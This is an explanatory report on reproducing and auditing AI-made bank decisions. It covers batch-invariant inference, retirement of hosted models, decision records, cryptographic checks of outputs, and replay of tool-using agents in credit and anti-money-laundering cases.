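Another test compared local and hosted models, using the tightest controls each one offered. The local 3-billion-parameter model gave its usual verdict in all 320 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, hosted by the AI company Anthropic, gave it in 319 of 320 at temperature zero. Claude Opus 5, which doesn't accept a temperature setting, gave it in 959 of 960. In the one exception, Opus changed a clear credit approval to a referral, citing a single delinquency.

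These results undercut the claim that hosted models can't be re-run. Han's two exceptions show that nobody can guarantee the same verdict, but the results suggest that a re-run is still useful evidence, at least while the provider offers the same model. The Opus result is more striking because that model was presumably still sampling its tokens at random. For most verdicts, it apparently gave one answer such a high probability that the sampling hardly mattered.

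Han presents the exceptions as counterexamples, not as rates. If the 32 cases were a random sample of a bank's decisions, one unstable case would be compatible with up to about 14% of all the bank's decisions being unstable. Han turned off the hosted models' extended reasoning, so they generated fewer tokens in which rounding errors could change the output. People also tend to dispute borderline decisions, where a model is more likely to give different answers to the same prompt.

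A reviewer can still learn a lot by re-running the same prompt. If a hosted model approves an applicant in 29 of 30 re-runs but the decision record shows a referral, the referral was probably the outlier, and the applicant has strong grounds for complaint.

### Kernels that ignore the batch

A *batch-invariant* kernel prevents batch effects by adding each request's numbers in the same order, however many other requests there are. In the four-number example, it would always calculate (a + b) + (c + d). Sums over a long text are harder to keep in a fixed order because they grow with every token. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 entries always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

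Random sampling can be repeatable too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program. The mode calculates the random draws from a seed sent with each request, so the same prompt and seed give the same answer at any temperature. It was 34% slower on average in LMSYS's tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, though other measurements of the slowdown vary widely.

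| Measured by | Test | Cost of batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens on one GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| Gond and colleagues | 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needs determinism | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One decode step for 32 requests | 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4 |
| Xin and colleagues | Two larger models on four GPUs, under various loads | 1.59 to 10.3 times as long per token |

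The largest gaps in the last row arose on overloaded servers whose queues kept growing. Much of the slowdown comes from using one conservative kernel for everything. Xin and colleagues' system keeps the fast kernels but prevents the batch from affecting which one is used, and it took only 1.01 to 1.22 times as long as normal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large open-weight model, also describes batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead in both training and use.

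Gond and colleagues avoid special kernels. Their server generates an answer at full speed, checks it in fixed-size blocks, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. It does this extra work only for requests that need determinism, which would suit a bank that uses one server for both loan decisions and casual questions. A bank with few decisions could also process them one at a time. This wastes most of a GPU's capacity, but that may not matter for a few hundred loans a day.

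### Who can switch it on

*Vosti* (2026), which presents a formally verified serving program, reports that SGLang, vLLM (SGLang's main open-source rival) and DeepSeek have brought such modes into production software. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature a beta. The feature supports recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, and its developers have validated it on several dozen open-weight models. Users turn it on with one setting when they start the server.

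Only the party that starts the server can use that setting. A bank that runs an open-weight model itself can therefore get exact reproduction if it accepts the drawbacks, but a bank that uses a hosted model has to ask the provider. It can test the provider's promise by sending the same prompt many times, but it can't see the configuration.

Even for the operator, the guarantee of identical output is limited. Zhao and colleagues do not extend it to different hardware, kernel versions, number formats or ways of splitting a model among GPUs. Xin and colleagues' system can produce different text after someone retunes it for new traffic. An operator who wants to reproduce a decision next year has to keep the whole installation, including the old software, as well as the model and the seed.

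A deterministic server, like a fixed seed, hides how close the model was to a different answer. A bank that uses one should also record the probabilities of the competing verdicts, or re-run important cases with different seeds, so that a reviewer can see which decisions were nearly tied.

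## When a hosted model has been changed or withdrawn

When a bank uses a hosted model, the provider runs the model and the bank reaches it over a network. The bank keeps only what it sent and what came back, whereas with an open-weight model that it runs itself, it can also keep the parameters, the software and even the GPU. The provider can replace the hosted model, remove a setting or stop serving it, even if the bank changes nothing.

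### A different model behind the same name

A bank's software names a model in each request it sends through an application programming interface (API), but the same name doesn't always lead to the same parameters. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026. Eight weeks later it deprecated the model and began routing requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A bank with "3.7 Flash" in its code would have kept getting answers, but from a different model. Google also offers names such as "gemini-flash-latest", which it deliberately moves to newer models, so a bank that wants to reproduce decisions should avoid those names.

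Google announced these changes. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) points out that users would have trouble noticing an unannounced revision because it would look like ordinary variation between runs. A bank can watch for such revisions by sending the model the same prompts every day. If an update changes the verdict in 10% of cases, a set of 30 cases with normally stable verdicts has a 96% chance of including at least one that changes, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96. The bank then knows roughly when the model changed, but it can't get the old version back.

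Providers also remove settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature or either of two related sampling controls. Earlier API versions already rejected unusual values for newer models. A bank that used an older Claude model at temperature zero to make its decisions loses that setting when it moves to the new API version, even if Anthropic still serves the model. Google deprecated the same three settings in July.

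### What a new version does to old decisions

Han ran the 32 invented financial cases from the previous section on four dated releases of Claude Opus, spanning 185 days. Each release received every case three times, with the same instructions. The second release gave the same usual verdict as the first in all 32 cases. Agreement with the first release then fell to 29 of 32 cases (0.906). Every changed verdict was more cautious than the original, such as "hold" instead of "buy".

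The cases that changed in the third release were not the ones that changed in the fourth, so a bank couldn't find the affected decisions by checking the ones that changed last time. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since Han took the most common verdict from only three runs. But Opus 5 almost never changed its verdict in Han's other test, so chance probably explains little. The size of the effect is much less certain, because three changes out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 2% and 25% even if the cases had been a random sample. Han doesn't claim to have detected a silent update, because the releases had different names.

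The newer releases may well make better decisions, but that doesn't help a reviewer find out why the bank refused someone in March.

Han found the same problem in the refreshed credit model mentioned earlier, which has no randomness. Han fitted a logistic regression with five inputs to 5,808 home-equity credit records, then refitted it on 7,745 records without changing the code. The policy was to approve applicants scoring below 0.45, deny those scoring 0.55 or above, and refer the rest to a person.

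The old and new versions ranked borrowers almost equally well on 1,937 applicants that neither had seen. The chance of rating a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one was 79.01% for the old version and 78.99% for the new one. But 23 applicants got a different decision, and a validator comparing only those percentages would see no reason for concern. The applicant in case 2270 went from 0.5580, a denial, to 0.5488, a referral. Her score had been 0.0080 above the threshold, so a drop of 0.0092 was just enough to change the decision. All 23 had started within 0.0161 of a threshold, and their scores had moved no further than other people's. At least 14 decisions differed between the versions under each of the 39 pairs of thresholds that Han tried, so the choice of thresholds doesn't explain the changes.

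Han had kept the old version, so it was easy to reproduce the denial and then test the reasons for it. Changing any one of three inputs brought the score below 0.55, as expected from the stated reasons. A bank that kept only the refreshed model could not do this, and would be at fault. With a hosted model, even a careful bank can be unable to do it, because it never had a copy of the old version.

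### How long hosted models last

Within weeks, Sarkar's own study could no longer be repeated as it was first run. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar used one commercial provider to test how consistently language models extract the structure of a prompt. On 17 August, Sarkar queried all fifteen models named in the study and found that ten were gone, including four of the eight in the main results. The provider had withdrawn them in two batches, on 16 June and 15 July. This provider may not be typical. The models were also open, so someone with the right hardware could presumably still run them, though not with the provider's software and settings.

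The withdrawals also prevented Sarkar from confirming a correction. An earlier version of the study reported that DeepSeek's models were inaccessible, because one of them had failed in every attempt. Sarkar later suspected that the study's software had caused the failures by cutting off any answer that took longer than 60 seconds. By then the provider had retired the DeepSeek model, so Sarkar could withdraw the claim but not confirm the cause. Sarkar could recheck most of the other results only because 293 raw outputs had been saved.

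The largest providers give more warning, but their models don't last long either.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Opus 4.1: 61 days' notice, retired 12 months after the date in its name |
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, as little as two weeks for previews | GPT-5: six months' notice, due to shut down 16 months after the date in its name |
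| Google | Varies by model | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 103 days' notice |

OpenAI reserves the right to retire models with less notice for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026, it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice instead of six. A bank's fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they are based on. Anthropic's retirement dates don't apply to Amazon Bedrock or to the version of its service that Google manages, so two banks using the same Claude model may lose access to it on different days.

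Loan decisions can remain open to question after the hosted model used to make them has been retired. Under Regulation B, American lenders must keep consumer credit applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. Applicants have five years to sue for discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The European register of model versions must go back at least three years. The eight Claude models that Anthropic retired in 2026 had lasted between 12 and 25 months from the dates in their names. Even the longest-lived would barely have stayed available for the 25-month record-keeping period of a decision made on its first day. For a decision made the day before a retirement notice, the bank may have only about two months before the model is withdrawn.

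Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the parameters of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It doesn't promise access to those models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number, though the company hopes to make past models available again one day. The commitment is valuable because losing the parameters would make a re-run permanently impossible, but a bank can't rely on it to answer a complaint.

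A model can also become unavailable to a reviewer before its provider retires it. Since 18 September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who were already using them. An outside reviewer who was not would have to access them through the bank's account.

Many lenders may lose the same model at once. Han examined 24.4 million American mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two automated underwriting systems handled between 78% and 90% of automated decisions each year. Over a third of the lenders sent more than 99% of their automated decisions to a single system. Han says this shows that lenders depend on the same systems, but not that they lost the ability to reproduce results.

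### Chat products and the API

Bank employees may also use a hosted model through a chat product, whereas a reviewer with hundreds of cases to re-run will usually prefer the API. The chat product and the API can behave differently even when the model has the same name. In *Challenges of Auditing*, a Duke University study, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' health questions to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's API. They asked each question three times on both, using new sessions with no history or personal data.

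With GPT-5.3, answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API, and 76% of ChatGPT's answers included a request for more information from the patient, compared with 54% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, ChatGPT's answers included such requests less often than the API's, at 52% compared with 77%. A reviewer therefore can't measure the difference between ChatGPT and the API once and use that measurement to correct later results.

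The medical content differed much less. Pu and colleagues compared the clinical concepts, such as diagnoses and tests, in pairs of GPT-5.3 answers. Two answers from the same source, either ChatGPT or the API, shared about 65% of their concepts, and one answer from each shared about 62%, so most of the variation was already present between repeated runs. The web pages that GPT-5.4 cited overlapped by only 17% to 18% between repeated runs, and by 11% between ChatGPT and the API.

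The differences arise partly because ChatGPT adds instructions that OpenAI doesn't fully publish, so the user's question is only part of the input *x*. The product may also set its configuration automatically. Pu and colleagues selected ChatGPT's special health mode for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight all concerned somebody else's health. If an employee asks a chat product whether a payslip looks forged, the bank should save the whole conversation, because a later test through the API would test a different system.

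### What a decision record must hold

Once the model is no longer available, a reviewer has only the decision record to work from. The level of reproducibility the bank wants determines what that record needs to contain.

| Field | Same distribution of verdicts | Same verdict | Exact output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete input, including added instructions, retrieved documents and earlier messages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
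| Model version and a copy of the parameters that someone can run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code and thresholds that turn the answer into a decision | Yes | Yes | Only to reproduce the decision as well |
| Random draws, or the seed and the generator's state | No | Yes, unless the temperature was zero | Yes, unless the temperature was zero |
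| Hardware, software versions, number format and division of work among GPUs | Rarely | For near-ties | Yes |
| Batch sizes, or use of batch-invariant kernels | Rarely | For near-ties | Yes |
| Original result, for comparison | Verdicts from repeated runs | Verdict | Full text |

A bank using a hosted model can record the code and thresholds, the settings it sent and the version it requested. It usually can't record the random draws, the hardware or the batches, and it has no copy of the parameters. It can therefore plan to reproduce at most the distribution of verdicts, and only while the provider serves that version. It should also record any later human edit or override, as it would with a conventional model.

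*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a working example, a tool that uses language models to look for hazards in systems such as automatic brakes and infusion pumps. Each run saves the versions of the tool and its code, the model's name, the temperature, the seed, the full command, and hashes of the system description and the governing instructions. Every call to a model adds a line with the time, the step, the settings, the number of tokens, the delay, any error, and hashes of the prompt and the response.

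By default the tool doesn't store the text itself, which limits the sensitive data in the log. A bank that uses this default should keep the text somewhere else, because a hash lets a reviewer confirm that a text is the original but can't be used to recover a lost prompt. Tetteh and colleagues accept that sending a seed and a temperature to a provider doesn't guarantee the same answer, and they rely on the log to prove what the tool sent and received.

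### Checking which model produced an answer

A complete decision record can still be false if someone at the bank edited an answer or the provider served a cheaper version of the model than the one it advertised.

Hashes can reveal the edit. A program hashes the prompt and the answer at the time of the decision, and the reviewer later hashes the stored text and compares the results. This takes very little computation. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody has publicly produced two different texts with the same hash under SHA-256, the method that Tetteh and colleagues use. Harmless changes, such as a database stripping a trailing space, can cause false alarms. A more serious weakness is that whoever can edit an answer can usually replace its hash too. The bank should therefore send the hashes to an outside party on the day of the decision, or include each entry's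 hash in the next entry, so that changing an old entry would alter every hash after it.

A signed log gives stronger evidence about where the answer came from. The provider takes the model's name, the time, and the hashes of the prompt and answer, and signs them with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, even years after the model has been withdrawn. Signing also takes little compute, but the provider has to offer it, and anyone who obtains the secret key can forge signatures. A valid signature shows that the provider vouched for the answer, but not that the named parameters produced it. If a provider reroutes requests but logs the model that the customer asked for, it could sign the wrong name by accident.

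A reviewer can check whether an answer came from the named model by recomputing it within a numerical tolerance. This requires the prompt, the stored answer, the settings and the model's parameters. The reviewer runs the whole text through the model in one pass, which is much quicker than generating it token by token. At temperature zero, each stored token should be the model's most probable token or nearly tied with it. The tolerance has to allow for rounding, or the reviewer could accuse an honest provider. In Yuan and colleagues' example, rounding erased a token's lead of almost six percentage points.

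The error rates depend on the model and the tolerance, and the reviewer has to measure them by running the genuine model on several machines. Suppose rounding makes one token in 10,000 fail the test, and the reviewer rejects a 500-token answer if at least three tokens fail. If failures are independent, the reviewer will wrongly reject about one in 50,000 answers from the genuine model. The reviewer would almost always catch a substitute model that fails on 5% of tokens, but would catch a slightly altered version that fails on 0.1% of tokens only about 1.4% of the time.

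A one-word answer such as "approve" is almost no evidence of which model wrote it, because many models would have given the same answer. Randomly sampled text is also harder to test unless the provider saved the random draws, since an unlikely token may have been chosen by chance. If the parameters are secret, only the provider or someone it trusts can do the test.

Cryptographic proofs of inference avoid that last problem. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds it to one set of model parameters without revealing them. For each answer, it then computes a proof that those parameters produce that answer from the prompt. The reviewer's software can check the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer, even after the model is retired.

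Checking a proof is fast, but producing one generally takes far more computing than producing the answer, so proofs suit a few disputed decisions better than everyday use. In a sound scheme, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing, though the software may have bugs. The reviewer still has to confirm that the commitment matches the model the validators tested. Unless the scheme also fixes the random draws in advance, the provider could generate ten answers and prove only the one it prefers. None of these methods can establish that the applicant's income figure was correct or that the decision was sensible.

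### Proof drills

A bank can find out whether its records are usable before an examiner does. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* proposes an exercise in which staff from several departments reconstruct one past case within a time limit. It suggests 72 hours as a possible starting limit, which would vary with the risk.

The team has to produce a short file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. The file has four parts:

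- a timestamped trail of the input, the output, the action taken and any human edits
- the system in force that day, including the model version, instructions, key settings and approvals of material changes
- the main inputs behind the outcome, and where each came from
- the person responsible, the checks made, how the system was performing at the time, and any later changes with the reasons for them

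In the essay's example, a firm uses AI to rank customer complaints, and an investigator asks why the firm gave one safety complaint a low priority. The firm can produce an ethics statement and a governance chart, but not the record connecting the complaint to the ranking. Under the proposal, the missing record would count as a gap in the firm's controls, not as proof of wrongdoing. The firm would name someone to fix the gap and then repeat the drill.

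The drill takes little effort and is probably a good idea, but The Regulatory Review offers no results from firms that have tried it. The proposal calls for a recent case, which makes the drill too easy for a bank with hosted models, because the provider will usually still be serving the model. The bank should include cases close to the end of the retention period and at least one from a model that no longer exists. Someone outside the team should choose them at random. Even then, a few drills don't prove much. A bank that can't reconstruct 10% of its cases will still pass four drills in a row about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

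### What a bank can do about it

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to keep as much knowledge of a vendor's model in-house as possible, and to have contingency plans in case the model became unavailable or the vendor stopped supporting it. The vendor section of the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance covers validation, monitoring and the documentation of customised models, but no longer mentions contingency plans. The guidance also excludes generative AI. A bank that follows only the current text could therefore have no contingency plan even when its provider has already scheduled a model's retirement.

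In its contract, a bank could ask for longer notice, a ban on rerouting its requests, signed logs, and the right to have disputed decisions re-run after the model is retired. It could also ask the provider to deposit the parameters with a third party, though a provider is unlikely to release its most valuable asset for one customer. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date. A large bank can probably negotiate some of these terms, but a small one will most likely have to accept the standard contract.

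A bank has much more control over an open-weight model, because it can keep the parameters and the whole installation, and no provider can withdraw them. But it has to pay for the hardware, maintain old software and find staff who can run it. It may also be tempted to choose a model that is too weak. The perfectly reproducible system in Han's tests on real credit applications was a very small local model, with 3 billion parameters, run at temperature zero. It approved all 32 applicants, including 12 whom the older credit model had denied. A bank should compare larger models on accuracy before it considers reproducibility.

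Han also suggests delegating less to systems that the bank can't reproduce. For example, a hosted model could extract the income from an applicant's documents, and the bank could then use its own formula to decide on the loan. A reviewer can recalculate the formula's output and check the income against the payslip, even if the hosted model is no longer available. For most loans, this is better than using a hosted model to make the decision, because if the model is withdrawn, the bank loses only a step that a person can easily check.

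The notice period is the bank's last chance to collect evidence about decisions a hosted model has already made. In that time, the bank should re-run every disputed case, and those close to a threshold, on the old model. Running 100 open complaints 30 times each takes 3,000 requests, which a bank can easily finish in 60 days. It should save the full answers and run the replacement on the same cases. If someone complains a year later about a decision outside that set, the bank will have only its original record.

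## Re-running an agent that uses tools

An agent gathers most of its input while it works, because each tool's result shapes its next call. A bank that saved only the prompt is therefore missing most of the input.

### One money-laundering alert

Banks use software to flag suspicious transactions, and someone has to decide what to do about each alert. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) lists three outcomes for these anti-money laundering (AML) alerts: the activity may have an innocent explanation, need further monitoring, or deserve a deeper investigation and possibly a report to the authorities.

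Suppose a furniture importer receives nine payments of just under $10,000 in one week. The agent's prompt contains the alert, the bank's instructions and a list of tools. The run goes like this:

1. The agent opens the customer's profile, which gives a medium risk rating.
2. It retrieves 90 days of transactions and finds that the money went to a foreign company within a day.
3. It checks that company against a sanctions list and finds no match.
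4. It searches the web and finds a news article about a fraud inquiry into the company's director.
5. It asks a second agent to summarise the importer's invoices.
6. It gives the verdict "escalate" and opens a ticket for a human investigator.

This sequence is the agent's trajectory. Nobody fixed it in advance, and the agent checked the foreign company only because the transactions involved it. The model in *AMLBench* (2026) that traces funds through blockchain transactions also picks one or more lookups, adds the results to its history, and picks again until it submits an answer. If an early result changes, every later lookup can change too.

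### What a later run would find

Six months later, a reviewer gives the same agent the same alert.

| Source | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| Customer database | The bank raised the importer's risk rating because of the first escalation |
| Sanctions list | The foreign company is now on it |
| Web search | The article is gone, or there are ten more about the director's arrest |
| Agent's memory | It now holds notes from hundreds of other alerts, perhaps including this one |
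| Second agent | It summarises the same invoices differently |

The first row is especially awkward, because the original decision changed the data. A second escalation might simply follow from the first.

The agent's last step causes a different problem, because running it again will open a second ticket. An agent with more authority might freeze the account twice. The word "replay" can be misleading, because in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, replaying from a checkpoint keeps the results of earlier steps but runs the later ones again. According to LangChain's *use time travel*, that includes model calls and API requests, which may return different results. A reviewer should work on a disconnected copy, with stand-ins for any tool that changes something.

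Even a careful copy can miss part of the original state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested this without running a model. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and reran the agents' recorded code in fresh copies of the apps. Under the documented settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before each step, 68 matched.

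Most of the original mismatches were harmless. In 25 of the 29, the printed text differed because of login-token expiry times, and at least 24 of those runs still ended with the right data. The other four ended with different data, although their printed output and test results matched. In another case, two reconstructions passed every check and held identical data, but the same password-reset request then stored different codes in each because their random number generators were in different positions, which none of the checks covered.

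### Four levels of agreement

Two runs on the importer's alert can agree in several ways. They have the same *verdict* if both escalate. They have the same *tool sequence* if both call the profile, transaction, sanctions and search tools in that order. They have the same *arguments* if the inputs to those calls also match, such as both requesting 90 days of transactions rather than one requesting 90 and the other 30. They have the same *full trajectory* if the results, the model's intermediate text and the verdict match as well.

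An agent commonly takes its actions in a different order when it is re-run. This is often harmless, since it rarely matters whether the agent reads the profile or the sanctions list first. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task on two sets of general assistant and customer-service tasks. The agents chose similar kinds of action each time but varied the order more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

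### Khatchadourian's studies of financial agents

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) measured this on financial work. The paper changed substantially during 2026, and the figures here are from the March version. The study covers 4,705 runs of seven models on three tasks, each with 50 invented cases and known correct answers. In the compliance task, the agent can check a sanctions list, read a customer profile and calculate a risk score before it escalates, dismisses or investigates an alert. In the data-operations task, it handles errors in financial records by fixing, escalating or quarantining them. A case counts as repeated only if all its runs agree.

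On data operations, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its verdict on 84% of cases but its ordered tool sequence on only 26%. The repeated verdicts are weak evidence that the agent reaches stable conclusions by different routes. The model chose quarantine on 94% of cases and was right on 14%. A program that ignored the case and picked quarantine at random 94% of the time would give the same verdict in all three runs on about 83% of cases (0.94³ ≈ 0.83).

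The compliance results vary more between models.

| Model, March 2026 version | Same verdict | Same tool sequence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 86% | 92% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82% | 44% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 44% | 69% |

GPT-OSS used the same tools on every run for 46 alerts and reached the same verdict on every run for 43, so on at least three alerts it used the same tools every time but gave different verdicts. A reviewer can't infer that the verdict is stable because the tool sequence is, or the reverse.

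Half of the 50 alerts should have been dismissed, so a program that dismissed everything would have been more accurate than three of these four models. The March version nevertheless recommended small, repeatable models for AML triage, on the grounds that nobody can validate the accuracy of an unstable one. Khatchadourian added that this did not justify deploying a model that is right 30% of the time. But a bank can measure an unstable model's accuracy by running it repeatedly, as it would with any random system, so the recommendation seems wrong to put repeatability before accuracy.

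The March version also reported no detectable relationship between repeating a verdict and getting it right. The correlation was −0.11 across 21 combinations of model and task, with a 95% interval from −0.49 to 0.31. The interval includes moderate relationships in either direction.

The follow-up study, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), corrects some of this record. The Claude requests had omitted the temperature setting, although the logs listed it as zero. A software fault could also have replaced an unreadable answer with a default verdict without recording the substitution, which may have made some verdicts look more stable than they were. The old records held only the names of the tools, not the arguments passed to them.

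In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran each of two newer models three times on every compliance and data-operations case and also recorded the arguments and results of the tool calls. Each score below is the share of a case's runs that matched its most common verdict or path, averaged across cases.

| Model | Verdict | Tool sequence | Sequence, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
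| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

With three runs, this score can't fall below 33%, so 45% is low. The verdict scores are much higher than the 84% in the March version, but the newer models may be no steadier, because the measure is different. If 84% of cases have three matching verdicts and the rest split two to one, the new measure gives 0.84 + 0.16 × ⅔ ≈ 95%.

The tools always returned the same data for the same request, so none of this variation came from changing databases. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. In two of the runs, its search of past fixes found a record of 50 similar cases that had all been escalated. In the other run, it worded the search slightly differently and found nothing. A reviewer who compared only verdicts and tool names would have missed that one of the three decisions lacked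 this evidence.

An older case, from Gemini 2.0 Flash, is more worrying. All three runs gave the verdict "escalate", but only one called the tool that passes the problem to a person. If an agent handling the importer's alert gave that verdict without calling the tool, the file would be marked "escalated" but no investigator would receive it.

Variation is much easier to control when the bank fixes the steps. On a separate task that always required the same four lookups, two small local models exactly repeated their verdicts, text, arguments and results in every case Khatchadourian could score. A bank could likewise fix the profile, transaction and sanctions checks and let the agent choose only the later lookups.

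Agreement is also good evidence only if the records are complete. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call, and then all the calls, from the records of 48 runs. Agreement stayed perfect because every record had lost the same thing. Checking for required tools exposed the deletions in only 24 of the runs, since the other 24 didn't need any tools. Comparing the records with a separate log, written as each tool finished, exposed the deletions in all 48.

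### How the arrangement of agents changes the verdict

When several agents share the work, someone has to decide what each one sees. In Han's ten-agent system, only the first three agents read the case, and the rest read reports. At temperature zero, its verdicts were as repeatable as those of a single agent using the same small model, but the two systems agreed on only 16 of the 32 invented cases. Each case allowed two or three verdicts, so two systems choosing at random would have agreed on between a third and a half of the cases.

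Han calls the arrangement of agents a hidden policy layer. By adding nine agents, an engineer could change half of a bank's decisions, which no bank would adopt as a written rule. The bank should therefore require the same approval for a new arrangement as for a new credit threshold.

Adding still more agents made the verdicts more uniform. In Han's runs without a fixed temperature, the share of runs that gave a case's usual verdict rose from 75% with five agents to 87.5% with forty. But the forty-agent system escalated all eight money-laundering cases, including some that a single agent had cleared. On 32 real credit applications, a fifty-agent version using a 3-billion-parameter model denied 30, while one using an 8-billion-parameter model referred 30 to a person.

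The samples are small. Adding agents also adds model calls and text, so the handoffs may not be the only cause. Claude Sonnet 5, a far stronger model, also gave less varied verdicts with forty agents than with one.

### Replaying a recording

Developers can avoid all this variation by recording everything the agent receives and feeding it back later. *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents agrepl, an open-source tool that does this.

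1. The developer starts the agent through agrepl, which places a proxy (an intermediary program) between the agent and the network.
2. Whenever the agent's program sends a request to the model or a tool, the proxy forwards it and saves both the request and the response.
3. To replay the run, agrepl starts the same program again with no network access.
4. When the program sends a request, agrepl looks for the matching request in the recording and returns the stored response.
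5. agrepl compares the two runs and separates meaningful differences from noise, such as changes in the technical headers of a web response.

For the importer's alert, the program requests the model's next step and receives the stored instruction to open the customer's profile. It then requests the profile and receives the stored copy. This continues until it receives the stored verdict, "escalate". The stored responses also prevent side effects, because the request to open a ticket never leaves the computer.

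Mudasiru reports perfect fidelity over 250 replays of five workloads, and the median step took 98.3% less time than in the original run. The agrepl readme describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution", and the steps were so fast because the model never ran.

If the recorded run escalated the importer, all 250 replays will escalate it too, whether the model escalates it in every run, half of its runs or one in a thousand. The replays are therefore no evidence of what the model would do if someone asked it again.

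The perfect score does show that the recording contained every response the program needed and that the code around the model handled those responses the same way both times. A missing response would have left the replay with nothing to return, and a change in how the code handled the responses would have led to different requests or a different result. A replay would probably have caught the calls that Khatchadourian deleted, since the model's stored instructions would still have included them.

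A proxy captures only network traffic, though, so it misses any reads of local files or the computer's clock. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a different recorder with a strict mode that fails if a step depends on the clock. The paper calls a successful strict replay "a proof that the run is reproducible". That is true of the program but not of the model, because the replay takes the model's answers from storage.

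### Running the model on recorded evidence

To check whether the model would make the same decisions again, a reviewer can run it live and take only the tool results from the recording. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a system that lets developers choose which calls run live and which come from the recording. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes reporting how often the live model chooses the recorded action, instead of claiming that the run is reproducible.

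Replaying stored tool results works until the model makes a request that was not recorded. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out that a system which returns stored results in a fixed order will give an agent the wrong data as soon as it swaps two lookups. Matching each result to its request fixes this, but it cannot supply a result for an unrecorded request. If the live model requests 30 days of transactions and the recording has 90, the reviewer has to get the answer from a dated copy of the database or stop the run. Such mismatches will be common, given how often arguments varied in the July tests.

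Each kind of test suits different questions about the importer's alert.

| Test | Questions it can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the whole recording | What did the agent receive and do? Does a repair to the surrounding code work on these responses? | The model's answers are fixed |
| Repeat the recorded tool calls on a dated copy of the bank's systems | Did the tools really return these results? | The copy may lack hidden state |
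| Run the model live on recorded results | Would it escalate again? Which piece of evidence mattered? Does a new prompt or model fix the fault? | The model may ask for something unrecorded |
| Run everything live | How does the bank handle such an alert today? | The evidence has changed |

Suppose the importer's lawyer argues that the agent escalated only because of the news article, which was about another man with the same name. The reviewer first replays the recording and confirms that the article reached the model before the verdict, so the bank and the lawyer can argue from the same facts. The reviewer then runs the model live from that point, 30 times with the article and 30 times without it. If it escalates 27 times with the article and 12 times without, the article made a large difference, although the payments alone were sometimes enough.

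Some of the runs without the article will probably search again using words that aren't in the recording. The reviewer should report those runs separately rather than drop them, because a model that keeps searching may have been undecided. If 10 of the 30 runs ended this way, the true number of escalations could be up to 10 higher than the observed count.

If the provider has withdrawn the original model, the reviewer can still replay the recording and check the tool results, but can no longer find out whether the article changed the verdict.

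## What can be reviewed when the reasoning stays hidden

Suppose a bank runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, keeps every input and setting, and can reproduce any refusal word for word. If an applicant disputes her refusal, the bank can rerun the model and get the same result, but she still won't know why the model refused her or whether it was right to.

### A system that approved everyone

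The gap between reproducing a decision and deciding well is widest in Han's test on 32 real home-equity applications, which came from the data behind the refreshed credit model. The older version of that model had approved 10, referred 10 to a person and denied 12. Han gave the applications, five times each, to systems built on a 3-billion-parameter language model.

To measure whether a system still told applicants apart, Han used the entropy of its verdicts:

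D = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln 3

Here pₖ is the share of applications whose most common verdict was k, and 3 is the number of permitted verdicts. D is 0 if every application gets the same verdict and 1 if the verdicts are evenly spread.

| System | Runs giving the usual verdict | Approve / refer / deny | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older credit model | 100% | 10 / 10 / 12 | 0.997 |
| One model call, temperature zero | 100% | 32 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
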